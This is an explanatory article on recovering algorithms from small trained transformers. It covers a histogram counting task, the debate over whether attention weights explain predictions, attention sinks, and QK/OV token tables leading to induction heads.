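# Recovering the algorithm inside a small trained transformer: attention patterns, embedding overlaps and feed-forward probes

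## What is inside a small transformer and what it means to recover its algorithm

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of symbols and makes a prediction at each position. Engineers choose how many layers it has, how wide they are, and the order of its operations. The numbers inside it start out random, and a training program adjusts them over thousands or millions of examples to reduce the errors in its predictions. If training goes well, the network performs its task using a procedure that nobody wrote.

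Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such procedures. In *Transformers for software engineers*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs, Nelson Elhage, who worked on the problem at the AI company Anthropic, compares this to reverse-engineering a large computer program without the source code. An engineer can trace a run of the network step by step and read every number along the way, but lacks an explanation of those numbers that a person can follow and use to predict what the network will do.

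### The histogram task

Much of this work uses tasks that can be described in one sentence. In the histogram task, the network reads a sequence of tokens (input symbols, here letters) and outputs, for each one, how often it occurs in the sequence. Given the input [A, B, D, D, B, B], the correct output is [1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3]. In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2025) took this task from earlier work on RASP, a small programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and trained thousands of small networks on it.

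A programmer would solve this with a loop and a tally for each letter. A one-layer transformer has neither, so it has to produce the 3 at every B in a single pass over the input, using only multiplication, addition and a simple non-linear function applied at two points.

### One layer, step by step

The input is a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_L$ of length $L$, where each $x_i$ comes from an alphabet of $T$ tokens.

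The first step is a table lookup. The network holds a table $W_E$ with one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the alphabet. The row for token $t$ is its token embedding, $e_t$. Position $i$ starts with the row for its own token:

$$h_i = e_{x_i}$$

Next comes attention, the only step that moves information between positions. Two learned matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, turn each position's vector into a query and a key, and the inner product of a query with a key gives a score for that pair of positions:

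$$s_{ij} = \frac{(h_i W_Q)\cdot(h_j W_K)}{\sqrt{d}}$$

A high score means that position $i$ will take a lot from position $j$. The scores can be any size, positive or negative, so most transformers pass each row of them through a function called softmax, which makes every entry positive and makes the row add up to 1:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m=1}^{L}\exp(s_{im})}$$

The full grid of $a_{ij}$ for one input is the attention pattern.

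The network then uses row $i$ of the pattern to form a weighted sum over all positions, and adds the sum to what position $i$ already held:

$$h'_i = h_i + \sum_{j=1}^{L} a_{ij}\, h_j W_V W_O$$

The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what a position passes on when another position attends to it. Behrens and colleagues fix the product of these matrices to the identity, so attention in their models passes on the embeddings unchanged. The result, $h'_i$, is the mixed token.

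Each layer adds its output to the old vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector is the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream.

Last comes the feed-forward layer, which works on each position separately with the same weights. It multiplies the mixed token by a matrix $W_1$, adds a fixed vector $b_1$, sets every negative number to zero (the function ReLU) and multiplies again:

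$$f(h'_i) = \mathrm{ReLU}(h'_i W_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

The middle of this layer has $p$ numbers, called hidden neurons. The output has $C$ numbers, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score. Training treats the counts as separate labels, so the network gets no credit for answering 2 when the right answer is 3.

To work through the example by hand, suppose the embeddings of A, B and D have length 1 and are at right angles, and suppose $W_Q$ and $W_K$ make the score equal to the inner product of two embeddings. Behrens and colleagues use these settings in one of their hand-built models. The score is then 1 for two equal letters and 0 for two different ones. At a B, softmax gives each of the three Bs a weight of $2.718/(3\times 2.718+3)$, or 0.244, and each other letter 0.090. The mixed tokens are as follows.

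| Letter at the position | Amount of $e_A$ | Amount of $e_B$ | Amount of $e_D$ | Correct count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.352 | 0.389 | 0.259 | 1 |
| D | 0.106 | 0.318 | 1.576 | 2 |
| B | 0.090 | 1.731 | 0.179 | 3 |

The position's own letter is always the one with an amount above 1, because the residual addition contributes 1 to it. Without that 1, B would have the largest share at the A. The amount above 1 rises with the count, so after attention the vector contains the answer. The feed-forward layer then has to turn 1.352 into "1" and 1.731 into "3", whichever letter is involved. Trained networks have two quite different ways of doing the whole task, one that compares tokens during attention and one that stores the entire alphabet in the feed-forward layer.

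Language models add a few parts to this basic design. Their attention layers have several heads, each with its own $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and the layer's output is the sum of the heads' outputs. The feed-forward layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a final unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the stream into one score, called a logit, for each word in the vocabulary. In models that predict the next word, each position can take information only from itself and earlier positions. Language models also need some way to encode word order, which the counting models don't need because shuffling the letters just reorders the answers in the same way. In some models, including several of the counting models, every input starts with a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token.

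### Weights, activations and interventions

A claim about what a trained network does can rest on its weights, its activations or interventions on it, and the kind of evidence matters a good deal.

The weights $W_E$, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$, $W_O$, $W_1$, $b_1$, $W_2$ and $b_2$ are the numbers learned in training, and they stay the same for every input. A counting model with an alphabet of 32 letters, 32 numbers per embedding, 32 hidden neurons and 10 possible answers has 4,458 of them. In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) observe that most interpretability methods run a model over inputs, and contrast these with an approach that interprets the parameters directly, without any input. This approach is attractive because its findings are more general, since a fact about the weights does not depend on which examples somebody tried.

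Individual entries in the weights and embeddings mean very little. If we apply any rotation of $d$-dimensional space to every embedding, and the matching rotation to every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, nearly all the numbers change but every score and output stays the same. Elhage and colleagues describe this by saying that the residual stream has no privileged basis. To interpret the weights, we therefore have to look at combinations that the rotation leaves unchanged, such as the inner product of two embeddings or the product of several consecutive matrices.

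Activations are the numbers a network computes on one particular input. The vectors $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are activations, and so is the attention pattern. Confusingly, people commonly call the pattern's entries $a_{ij}$ "attention weights". Neel Nanda's glossary, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, uses the phrase too, but defines an attention weight as an activation, one number for each pair of positions. In the worked example, [A, B, D, D, B, B], the B in second place takes 0.244 from the B in fifth place. Changing the last letter to an A changes that entry to 0.288, even though the network itself is the same. A picture of an attention pattern therefore records only one run, and any generalisation from it rests on a single example.

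In some of the models that Behrens and colleagues train, however, the grid of $a_{ij}$ is itself a learned matrix that is the same for every input sequence, so the mixing pattern is part of the weights.

In an intervention, the experimenter changes something in the network and observes the effect. Usually, as Nanda's glossary describes, the experimenter runs the network up to some activation, replaces that activation with another value and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The replacement may be zero, an average or a value from a different input, and researchers call this ablation when the purpose is to see what the network loses. Elhage and colleagues record the attention patterns on one run and force the network to reuse them on the next, which separates the effect of the information's source from the effect of its content. An experimenter can also isolate a component and supply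 its inputs directly. Behrens and colleagues do this with the feed-forward layer, giving it artificial mixtures of embeddings and recording which count it outputs.

Interventions are needed because an activation can carry information that the rest of the network never uses. The table above shows that the count can be recovered from the mixed token at each position. Any method that examines only activations would therefore find the count there, but would not show whether the feed-forward layer uses it. The direct way to test this is to alter the amount that encodes the count and see whether the answer changes. However, a vector set to zero or a mixture made up by the experimenter may be an input that the earlier parts of the network would never produce, and the network's behaviour on such an off-distribution input may not resemble its behaviour on real ones.

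### What counts as a recovered algorithm

"Count how often each letter occurs" describes the task and gives the right answer on every input, so it would fit any network that does the task well. An algorithm recovered from a particular network has to match more of that network than its answers.

An explanation of a model should predict the model's outputs, including the wrong ones, on inputs that weren't used to find the explanation. Behrens and colleagues found that certain models with few numbers per embedding tended to overcount, so an explanation in which those models count perfectly would be false. Researchers can also choose new inputs that are a harder test of the explanation. Elhage and colleagues had concluded that certain attention heads find an earlier copy of the current token and copy whatever came after it. Ordinary text is a weak test of this because many words are easy to guess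 anyway, so they used a repeated block of random tokens. The heads still attended to the positions the explanation predicted.

A description of the algorithm should also name the part of the network that performs each step. In the counting example, that means saying which matrices make equal letters score higher than different ones, and which hidden neurons turn the mixture into an answer. Matching outputs are not enough to establish this. Behrens and colleagues built networks by hand that solve the histogram task perfectly and compared them with trained networks that also reach 100%, and the weights did not correspond. A hand-built network shows that an architecture can run a certain algorithm, but not whether training ever finds it.

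Once an explanation divides steps into parts, it also implies what should go wrong when a part is changed. In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) trained three one-layer transformers to predict a Markov chain, a random process in which the next symbol depends only on the present one. In each network, he isolated 3 dimensions of the 64-dimensional internal vector as the part the network uses to make its predictions. If he was right, the networks should work without the other 61 dimensions, and they did. Accuracy held up when he kept only the 3 dimensions and fell to chance when he removed only those 3, so he calls them sufficient and necessary. These tests don't show what the network computes in those dimensions, so he also fitted a model of how the vectors change from one symbol to the next, and found that it matched the dynamics of the Markov chain.

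A recovered algorithm also has to be much shorter than the network it describes, though nobody has a rule for how much shorter. A copy of the weights meets every test above but explains nothing. Elhage and colleagues rewrite the weights of a one-layer transformer with no feed-forward layer as tables over the vocabulary, then ask whether they "fully understand" the model. They answer that they understand it the way one understands a giant linear regression. No algorithmic mystery remains, but the tables hold far too much for anyone to keep in mind.

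### Why researchers use small models

With a toy task, the researcher knows the right answer to every input and has some idea of what a solution might look like, but neither is true of a model trained on internet data.

Some tasks have so few possible inputs that an explanation of the network can be checked on all of them. Schiffman also trains networks on addition modulo 53, where the network adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by 53. This task has 53 × 53 = 2,809 possible inputs, and a computer can go through them in a moment. The histogram task, with sequences of 10 letters from an alphabet of 32, has about $10^{15}$ possible inputs. That is too many to check, so Behrens and colleagues measure accuracy on 3,000 new ones.

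Small networks also take little enough compute that researchers can train many of them. Behrens and colleagues tried 196 combinations of embedding size and number of hidden neurons in six variants of the architecture, with five runs of each, for a total of 5,880 networks. Repeated training is useful because a single network may have quirks that come from its random starting point. Schiffman's three Markov networks all predicted almost as well as possible, yet their weights had almost no similarity to one another. That alone is weak evidence that they work differently, since rotating the residual stream would also make the weights dissimilar. But it does mean that a feature found in the weights of one run may be an accident of that run, and the simplest way to check is to train more networks.

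The drawback is that small models leave out parts of a standard transformer, sometimes large ones. Elhage and colleagues dropped the feed-forward layers from the models they studied, partly because they had had little success understanding them, and they acknowledged that these layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Behrens and colleagues keep the feed-forward layer but leave out word order and the rule that a position can attend only to what came before it. They think it plausible that similar vector arithmetic goes on in parts of large transformers, but they do not claim to know whether their findings would apply even to another simple task, such as sorting.

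## Reading attention patterns (from 2019)

Attention patterns are easy to plot, so researchers usually look at them first when they want to know how a transformer works. Since 2019 they have argued about how much attention weights explain a model's answers.

### From a plot to a test

Suppose a head in a language model puts most of its attention weight on the first position, and every input so far has begun with the BOS token. The head may be attending to that position regardless of the token there, or to BOS wherever it appears. Both hypotheses predict the same attention pattern on these inputs, so plotting more of them won't help. The researcher needs inputs where the predictions differ, such as ones with BOS in a later position.

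*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) uses two designs of this kind. (RoPE is a common way of encoding position.) The first moves BOS from the start of the sequence to position 16. In Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, heavy attention then appears at position 16 from Layer 1 on, so in this model BOS can attract it away from the start. The second repeats a single word, such as "home", with one "cat" among the copies. Token identity can't explain why a head would attend more to one "home" than another, so any difference has to come from the position or the neighbours. In pythia-1b, another small model, the first token attracts almost no concentrated attention on these sequences.

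After choosing the inputs, the researcher draws a grid for each attention head. Each row is a position that receives information, and each column is a position that supplies it. A vertical stripe means many positions attend to the same one. A line just below the main diagonal means each position attends to the one before it.

The next step is to average the attention weights over many inputs. If the tokens, including any special ones, are in random order, averaging by position cancels the effect of token identity, and averaging by token cancels the effect of position. A permutation test shows whether the averages differ by more than chance. To test for token identity, the researcher takes the last position's row from each input, shuffles the token labels within each row, recomputes the averages and repeats this a thousand times. If hardly any shuffle spreads the averages as widely as the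 real labels do, the weight depends on identity. The test for position works the same way with position labels. The labels must be shuffled within rows because the weights in a row add up to 1, so one high weight forces the others down. A model with many heads also needs a stricter threshold. BERT-base, a language model from Google, has 144 heads, so about seven would pass by chance at a 5% threshold.

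Averages can also hide what a head does. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) mentions a head that responds to apostrophes and attends to BOS the rest of the time. Its average pattern on ordinary text would be almost entirely BOS, so looking at single inputs is useful too.

### Does attention explain the prediction?

The 2019 dispute was mostly about text classifiers built on an LSTM, an older, recurrent kind of network that reads words one at a time and carries a running state from each word to the next. A single attention layer on top gives each word's state a weight, and the weighted sum determines the answer. People displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and took the highlighted words to be the reasons for the answer.

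Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this reading on text classification, question answering and inference between sentences. They compared each word's attention weight with its gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that word. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, averaged 0.37 on IMDb film reviews and about 0.1 on a set of newsgroup posts. They also left words out one at a time and recorded the change in output, which correlated similarly weakly with attention. When they replaced the recurrent encoder with one that processes each word separately, the IMDb correlation with gradients rose to about 0.65.

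They then changed the attention weights and left the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the model's original weights emphasised "waste", but different weights that emphasised "was" gave the same output. Randomly shuffling this review's weights changed the output, a number between 0 and 1, by a median of 0.006. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed the output by no more than 0.01, and often found some that were almost completely different. The main exception was detecting diabetes in hospital records, where a few words determine a positive diagnosis and taking weight away from them changed the output.

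In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test of attention. They checked whether a high weight at least marks a vector that matters to the layers after attention. They zeroed weights in classifiers with recurrent encoders, convolutional encoders or no encoder, and rescaled the remaining weights to add up to 1. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum would have shrunk to a size that never occurred in training. In the recurrent models with attention over sentences, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision but removing a random one did not in 7.6% to 12.2% of documents, depending on the dataset. In 84% to 90% of documents, neither removal changed the decision.

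Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the decision changed. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, more than half of the test documents needed fewer removals when items were removed in order of gradient than in order of attention. In the models without encoders, attention did about as well as gradients or better.

In both studies, attention looked much better when information had not already been mixed between words. A recurrent encoder spreads each word's content over the states of other words, so a weight on the state at "waste" isn't simply a weight on the word "waste". The same problem arises in a transformer from the second layer on, because the first layer has already mixed information between positions.

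Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to how Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights. A trained network computes these weights with parameters it learned together with all its others, but Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, without showing that any network would produce them. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, so they could adjust 179 weights while keeping only one output unchanged, which makes it unsurprising that they found alternatives.

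Wiegreffe and Pinter, who also worked with LSTMs, first checked whether the tasks needed attention by giving every word the same weight and comparing F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms. The score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News, a set of news articles. They dropped the two news datasets from the remaining tests because attention is hard to study in a model that can do without it. They also trained eight networks from different random starting points and found that, for patients without diabetes, the weights already varied a good deal between runs.

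"Attention is not not Explanation" tested whether a whole network could behave as Jain and Wallace's altered weights did. It trained adversaries, which are networks that imitate the original's predictions while attending elsewhere. On IMDb, one adversary scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, though its attention weights differed from the original's by an average of 0.615, where the maximum is about 0.69. On the diabetes records, the same training lowered the score to 0.690.

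They then built the attention weights from each network into a simple classifier that processes each word separately. Its F1 scores were as follows.

| Weights supplied to the simple classifier | Diabetes | Anemia | Film sentences (SST) | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the classifier itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
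| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights helped on every dataset, even in a different kind of network, so they contain information about which words matter for the task. The adversary's weights did as well as the LSTM's on anemia, but on the two film datasets they were much worse than equal weights.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "explanation". Wiegreffe and Pinter accept an explanation that is one plausible account among several, while Jain and Wallace want one that is faithful to the model. Recovering an algorithm requires a faithful explanation, and for that purpose the IMDb adversary supports Jain and Wallace's worry, since two networks gave nearly the same answers with very different attention patterns. Networks trained to match brackets can differ in this way without being trained to.

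### When the output doesn't determine the weights

None of these three studies tested a transformer. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, studied BERT and proved that different attention weights can give the same output within a single head. They call attention weights identifiable if the head's output uniquely determines them.

The proof is a matter of counting dimensions. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, one per token, and each value vector has $d_v$ numbers, 64 in BERT. If the sequence has more than $d_v$ tokens, some of these vectors are combinations of the others, and weight can move among them without changing the sum. In the smallest case, each value is a single number and three tokens have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) give an output of 2, and so do (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so nothing later in the network can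 tell the two patterns apart. In general, for a sequence of length $L$, the weights can change in at least

$$L - d_v - 1$$

independent directions while they remain positive, add up to 1 and give the same output. For a passage of 128 tokens in BERT, that makes 63 directions.

Brunner and colleagues therefore subtract the part of the pattern that cancels out and call the remainder effective attention. For passages of up to 64 tokens, it is the same as the raw pattern, and the correlation between the two falls as passages get longer. BERT's middle layers put a lot of raw attention on [SEP], a token that marks the end of a segment, but this peak disappears in the effective attention. Effective attention can be negative, which makes it hard to interpret as a share of anything. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a corrected pattern that is still a probability distribution.

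*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) raises an objection similar to Wiegreffe and Pinter's. The proof covers only the weighted sum, not how the head computes the weights. A head computes them from queries and keys, whose limited size restricts the possible patterns, so the head may be unable to produce many of the alternatives.

The counting network from the previous section illustrates both points. In [A, B, D, D, B, B] the three Bs pass on the same vector, so moving weight from one B to another does not change the output, even though the sequence is very short. But the three Bs also have the same key, so the network can only give them equal weights. The output does determine the total weight on B, which rises with the count.

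### Weighting attention by the length of the value vector

A weight is also only one of two factors in what a token contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed multiplying it by the length of the vector that the token passes on:

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, h_j W_V W_O \rVert = a_{ij}\,\lVert h_j W_V W_O \rVert$$

Suppose a position gives one token an attention weight of 0.7 and another a weight of 0.3, and the vectors they pass on have lengths of 0.1 and 2.0. Their contributions then have lengths of 0.07 and 0.6, so the second token contributes more than eight times as much as the first with less than half the attention weight.

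Kobayashi and colleagues found this effect in BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier work had shown that [SEP] gets large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the more weight [SEP] received, the shorter its vector tended to be, with a rank correlation of −0.69. For ordinary tokens the correlation was close to zero. They also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones (a correlation of 0.75 between length and rarity), while the weights were almost unrelated to how common a word is. BERT thus reduces the contribution of common words in a way that a plot of the weights would not show.

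The same authors also trained a transformer to translate German into English, used its attention to match German words with English ones, and compared the matches with alignments made by people. In the best layer, weights alone gave an error rate of 29.8 and weights multiplied by length gave 25.0, compared with 28.4 for fast_align, a program written for word alignment. These results came from matching German words with the English word the model had just read. When the authors instead used the English word it was about to produce, the layer with the largest contributions had an error rate of 83.0. A large contribution therefore does not necessarily reflect the relation a researcher is looking for.

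A vector's length also doesn't reflect its direction. Two equally long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel if they get equal weights, although each looks like a large contribution on its own. *Contribution Weights* (2026) also accounts for direction, which matters for the tokens that receive the most attention.

### Attention sinks

In many language models, heads put most of their weight on the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Xiao and colleagues coined the name while trying to save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. The model's predictions became drastically worse once the first few tokens dropped out, and keeping four of them fixed the problem.

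Softmax is one cause of attention sinks, because a head with nothing useful to add at some position still has to put its weight somewhere. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary* studies a task in which the model must output the average of the earlier tokens when it meets a trigger, and zero everywhere else. The paper proves that a one-layer softmax model can only get its error close to zero by putting nearly all its weight on BOS at non-trigger positions. The paper's trained softmax models did this. Models that used ReLU instead, which can make every weight zero, solved the task just as well and had no sink.

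The first token is a convenient place for the sink because every later position can attend to it. It also takes in nothing from other tokens, since none come before it, as *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out. Barbero and colleagues argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) that a sink helps deep models by slowing the mixing of information between tokens, which could otherwise make the tokens' vectors too similar. Their analysis predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts.

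If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the weight on it works as a volume control. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) derives this by leaving the sink out of the sum and rescaling the other weights. With the sink at position 1 and $v_j$ for the vector that token $j$ passes on, the head's output at position $i$ is

$$o_i \approx (1 - a_{i1}) \sum_{j>1} \frac{a_{ij}}{1 - a_{i1}}\, v_j$$

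The sum is a weighted average of the other tokens, and the factor in front scales it. When 95% of the weight is on the sink, the head adds only 5% of that average.

Not every sink has a value near zero, though. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on two tasks that produce the same vertical stripe for different reasons. In one task, a single head had to output nothing for some tokens and reproduce the others. It learned a sink whose value vector had almost no length. This was necessary because, if the longest value in the sequence has length 1, a head that puts 0.95 of its weight on one token can only keep its output to 0.05 or shorter when that token's value is no longer than about 0.105.

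In the other task, a two-layer model had to pick out one token and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The first layer sent nearly all its attention to that token, whose value vector was as long as the other tokens'. Every position received the same vector, so the layer's updates were all multiples of a single direction (a matrix of rank close to 1). The attention stripe therefore appeared in one model when the layer was doing nothing and in the other when it was copying one token's information to every position. Only the value vectors and the resulting updates distinguished the two cases.

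Fesser and colleagues then found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, a large transformer for images. In its early and middle layers, many sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Setting these values to zero changed little, but replacing them with ordinary values did a lot of damage. In the deeper layers, they found sinks with values of normal length and updates of rank close to 1. Zeroing those values changed the model's final vectors considerably, but replacing them with the sink's value from a different image did much less harm. These sinks therefore mostly add the same vector for every image, unlike the sink in the toy model, which carried something specific to the input.

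The evidence from language models is less complete, but it also suggests that some sinks are not idle. *Contribution Weights* set the first token's value to zero in layers 2 to 30 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In heads with small outputs, the output then turned towards the direction of the ordinary tokens, which suggests that the sink had been opposing them. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) treats the sink's value as a bias that all positions receive, and reports better performance after injecting extra information into the sink tokens. Some of the counting models even use BOS as the counter.

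Attempts to remove sinks can affect their two functions very differently. Fesser and colleagues trained image models with a gate that lets a head switch off its output directly. Do-nothing sinks fell from 0.25 per image to none, but sinks that broadcast a shared vector rose from 0.09 to 3.80. For language models, *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) added a learned sink that isn't a token. It absorbed much of the attention weight in some heads, while others kept using the first token as their sink.

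### What a pattern supports

An attention pattern supports a hypothesis about where information moves. If a head connects each B with the other Bs however the letters are arranged, it is a good candidate for the part of the network that compares letters, and the researcher knows to intervene on it. The pattern doesn't show what information moves, because the vector at a B may already contain information from other positions, and $W_V W_O$ may pass on only part of it. In a small model, multiplying the weight matrices can show what a head would pass on for every token in the alphabet.

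An attention pattern also doesn't show whether the model uses the information it attends to. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studied a language model that sometimes used a word it had been instructed not to use. The paper measured attention at the moment of answering, in the cases where the model was most inclined to say the word. The mention of the forbidden word in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it complied, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 either way. These are averages over heads, so one head may still have behaved differently in the failures, and only an intervention on that head could show whether it caused them.

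## Multiplying weight matrices into token tables (from 2021)

An attention pattern describes only one run of the model, and the individual entries of a weight matrix mean little on their own. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues addressed both problems by multiplying weight matrices so that the rows and columns of the product both correspond to tokens. Each entry then describes a pair of tokens that a person can name.

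### Splitting the model into paths

Consider a language model with one attention head and no feed-forward layer. At position $i$, the unembedding matrix turns the residual stream into logits:

$$\Big(e_{x_i} + \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, e_{x_j} W_V W_O\Big) W_U$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$e_{x_i} W_U + \sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\, e_{x_j} W_V W_O W_U$$

After this step, called path expansion, every term starts at a token and ends at the logits. The first term is the direct path, which skips attention. Each other term goes through the head from one position. In a layer with several heads, each head has its own sum of terms that go through it.

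Since the rows of $W_E$ are the token embeddings, we can calculate the products for the whole vocabulary at once. The direct path gives the table $W_E W_U$. It depends only on the current token, so the most it can learn is which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The path through the head gives the OV table:

$$W_E W_V W_O W_U$$

The row for a token lists what the head adds to each logit when it puts all its attention on that token. If it puts 0.3 of its attention there, it adds 0.3 times the row.

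The attention weights $a_{ij}$ come from scores, and in the first layer these also depend only on pairs of tokens. Substituting embeddings into the formula for the score gives the QK table, where $d_h$ is the number of dimensions in the head's queries and keys:

$$\frac{W_E W_Q W_K^\top W_E^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

Each row of the table corresponds to the token that attends, and each column to a token it can attend to. To predict a row of the attention pattern, one selects the entries for the tokens in the sequence from the current token's row of the table and applies softmax to them. Both tables can be computed without running the model.

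### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary is A, B and C, and each embedding has two numbers. The embeddings have length 1 and point 120 degrees apart, so a token's inner product with itself is 1 and with any other token −0.5. Let $W_Q W_K^\top/\sqrt{d_h}$ be twice the identity matrix, let $W_V W_O$ be four times the identity, and let $W_U$ be the transpose of $W_E$. With rows and columns in the order A, B, C, the tables are

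$$\text{QK} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 & -1\\ -1 & 2 & -1\\ -1 & -1 & 2\end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -2 & -2\\ -2 & 4 & -2\\ -2 & -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}$$

In the QK table, every token scores highest with itself, so the head attends to copies of the current token. In the OV table, every token raises its own logit by 4 and lowers the others by 2, so the head copies whatever it attends to.

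Now take the last position of [A, B, A]. The scores are 2, −1 and 2, and softmax turns them into weights of 0.488, 0.024 and 0.488. The head therefore adds 0.976 times the first row of the OV table and 0.024 times the second:

| Contribution | Logit for A | Logit for B | Logit for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3.85 | −1.85 | −2.00 |
| Direct path | 1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Total | 4.85 | −2.35 | −2.50 |

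The model predicts another A, as it would after any short sequence ending in A. To continue the pattern with B, it would have to find the earlier A and copy the token after it, which requires a second layer.

### Skip-trigrams and copying heads

Elhage and colleagues calculated these tables for attention-only language models, typically with 12 heads per layer and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. In a one-layer model, a QK entry connects the current token to an earlier one, and an OV entry connects the earlier token to a possible next token. Together they form a skip-trigram, such as "keep … in" followed by "mind". They found many skip-trigrams by searching for the largest entries. For example, after "Israel … K", one head raised the logit for "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

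Most of the heads used much of their capacity for copying. The tokeniser has a single token for "Ralph" with a space before it, but splits the name into "R" and "alph" when there is no space. Some heads attend from "R" back to the full name and raise the logit for "alph".

The tables also predict mistakes. The head's effect is an attention weight, which depends on the earlier and current tokens, multiplied by an OV entry, which depends on the earlier and next tokens. Neither table relates the current token to the next one. If a single head raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The 2021 paper reports many such errors, though it didn't measure how much they hurt the model's performance.

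An OV table for 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion entries, so a single number for how much a head copies would be useful. Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue $\lambda$ is the factor. For an OV table, an eigenvector is a weighted group of tokens, and a positive eigenvalue means that attending to the group raises the logits of the same group. The summary number is

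$$\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}$$

The measure equals 1 if every eigenvalue is positive and is close to 0 for a random matrix. It takes little compute because a product $AB$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues as $BA$, so they can be calculated from a 64 × 64 matrix instead of the huge table. By this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were copying heads.

The measure can miss exceptions, however. This OV table for two tokens has eigenvalues 1 and 3:

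$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -4\\ 2 & 5\end{pmatrix}$$

Both eigenvalues are positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. A matrix's eigenvalues always add up to the sum of its diagonal, here 4, so a positive total shows only that the head copies on average.

### Two layers and induction heads

In a two-layer model, the second layer reads a residual stream that the first layer has already changed. Suppose a first-layer head always attends to the previous token. Position $j$ then holds

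$$h_j = e_{x_j} + e_{x_{j-1}} W_V^{(1)} W_O^{(1)}$$

When a second-layer head computes a key from this vector, its score for positions $i$ and $j$ includes the term

$$\frac{e_{x_i} W_Q^{(2)} W_K^{(2)\top} \big(e_{x_{j-1}} W_V^{(1)} W_O^{(1)}\big)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

This also gives a table over pairs of tokens, but the second token is the one before position $j$. If the diagonal is large, the head attends to positions that come right after an earlier copy of the current token. In [A, B, A], the last A attends to the B, and a copying OV table then raises the logit for B. Elhage and colleagues call such heads induction heads.

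Here the first head's output enters the second head's keys, which is K-composition. It can also enter the queries (Q-composition) or the values (V-composition). To find which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues multiplied the matrices of every pair and measured the size of the product. For K-composition the measure is

$$\frac{\lVert W_V^{(1)} W_O^{(1)} W_K^{(2)} W_Q^{(2)\top} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_V^{(1)} W_O^{(1)} \rVert_F\; \lVert W_K^{(2)} W_Q^{(2)\top} \rVert_F}$$

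where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, the only pairs that stood out combined one previous-token head with several second-layer heads, through the keys.

That result was partly due to a software error. The library used for the analysis computed the norm with a shortcut like the one for eigenvalues, which isn't valid for norms. In the corrected figure, the previous-token head is still important, but two of the induction heads also rely on a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the simple two-head circuit was only part of the mechanism.

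Other evidence besides that figure supports the account of induction heads. If the account is right, the table that matches tokens and the OV table that copies them should both have mostly positive eigenvalues, and they did for all the induction heads. These heads were chosen for their large K-composition, but a large product can just as well have negative eigenvalues, so the test could have failed. The heads also worked on repeated random tokens, as described earlier.

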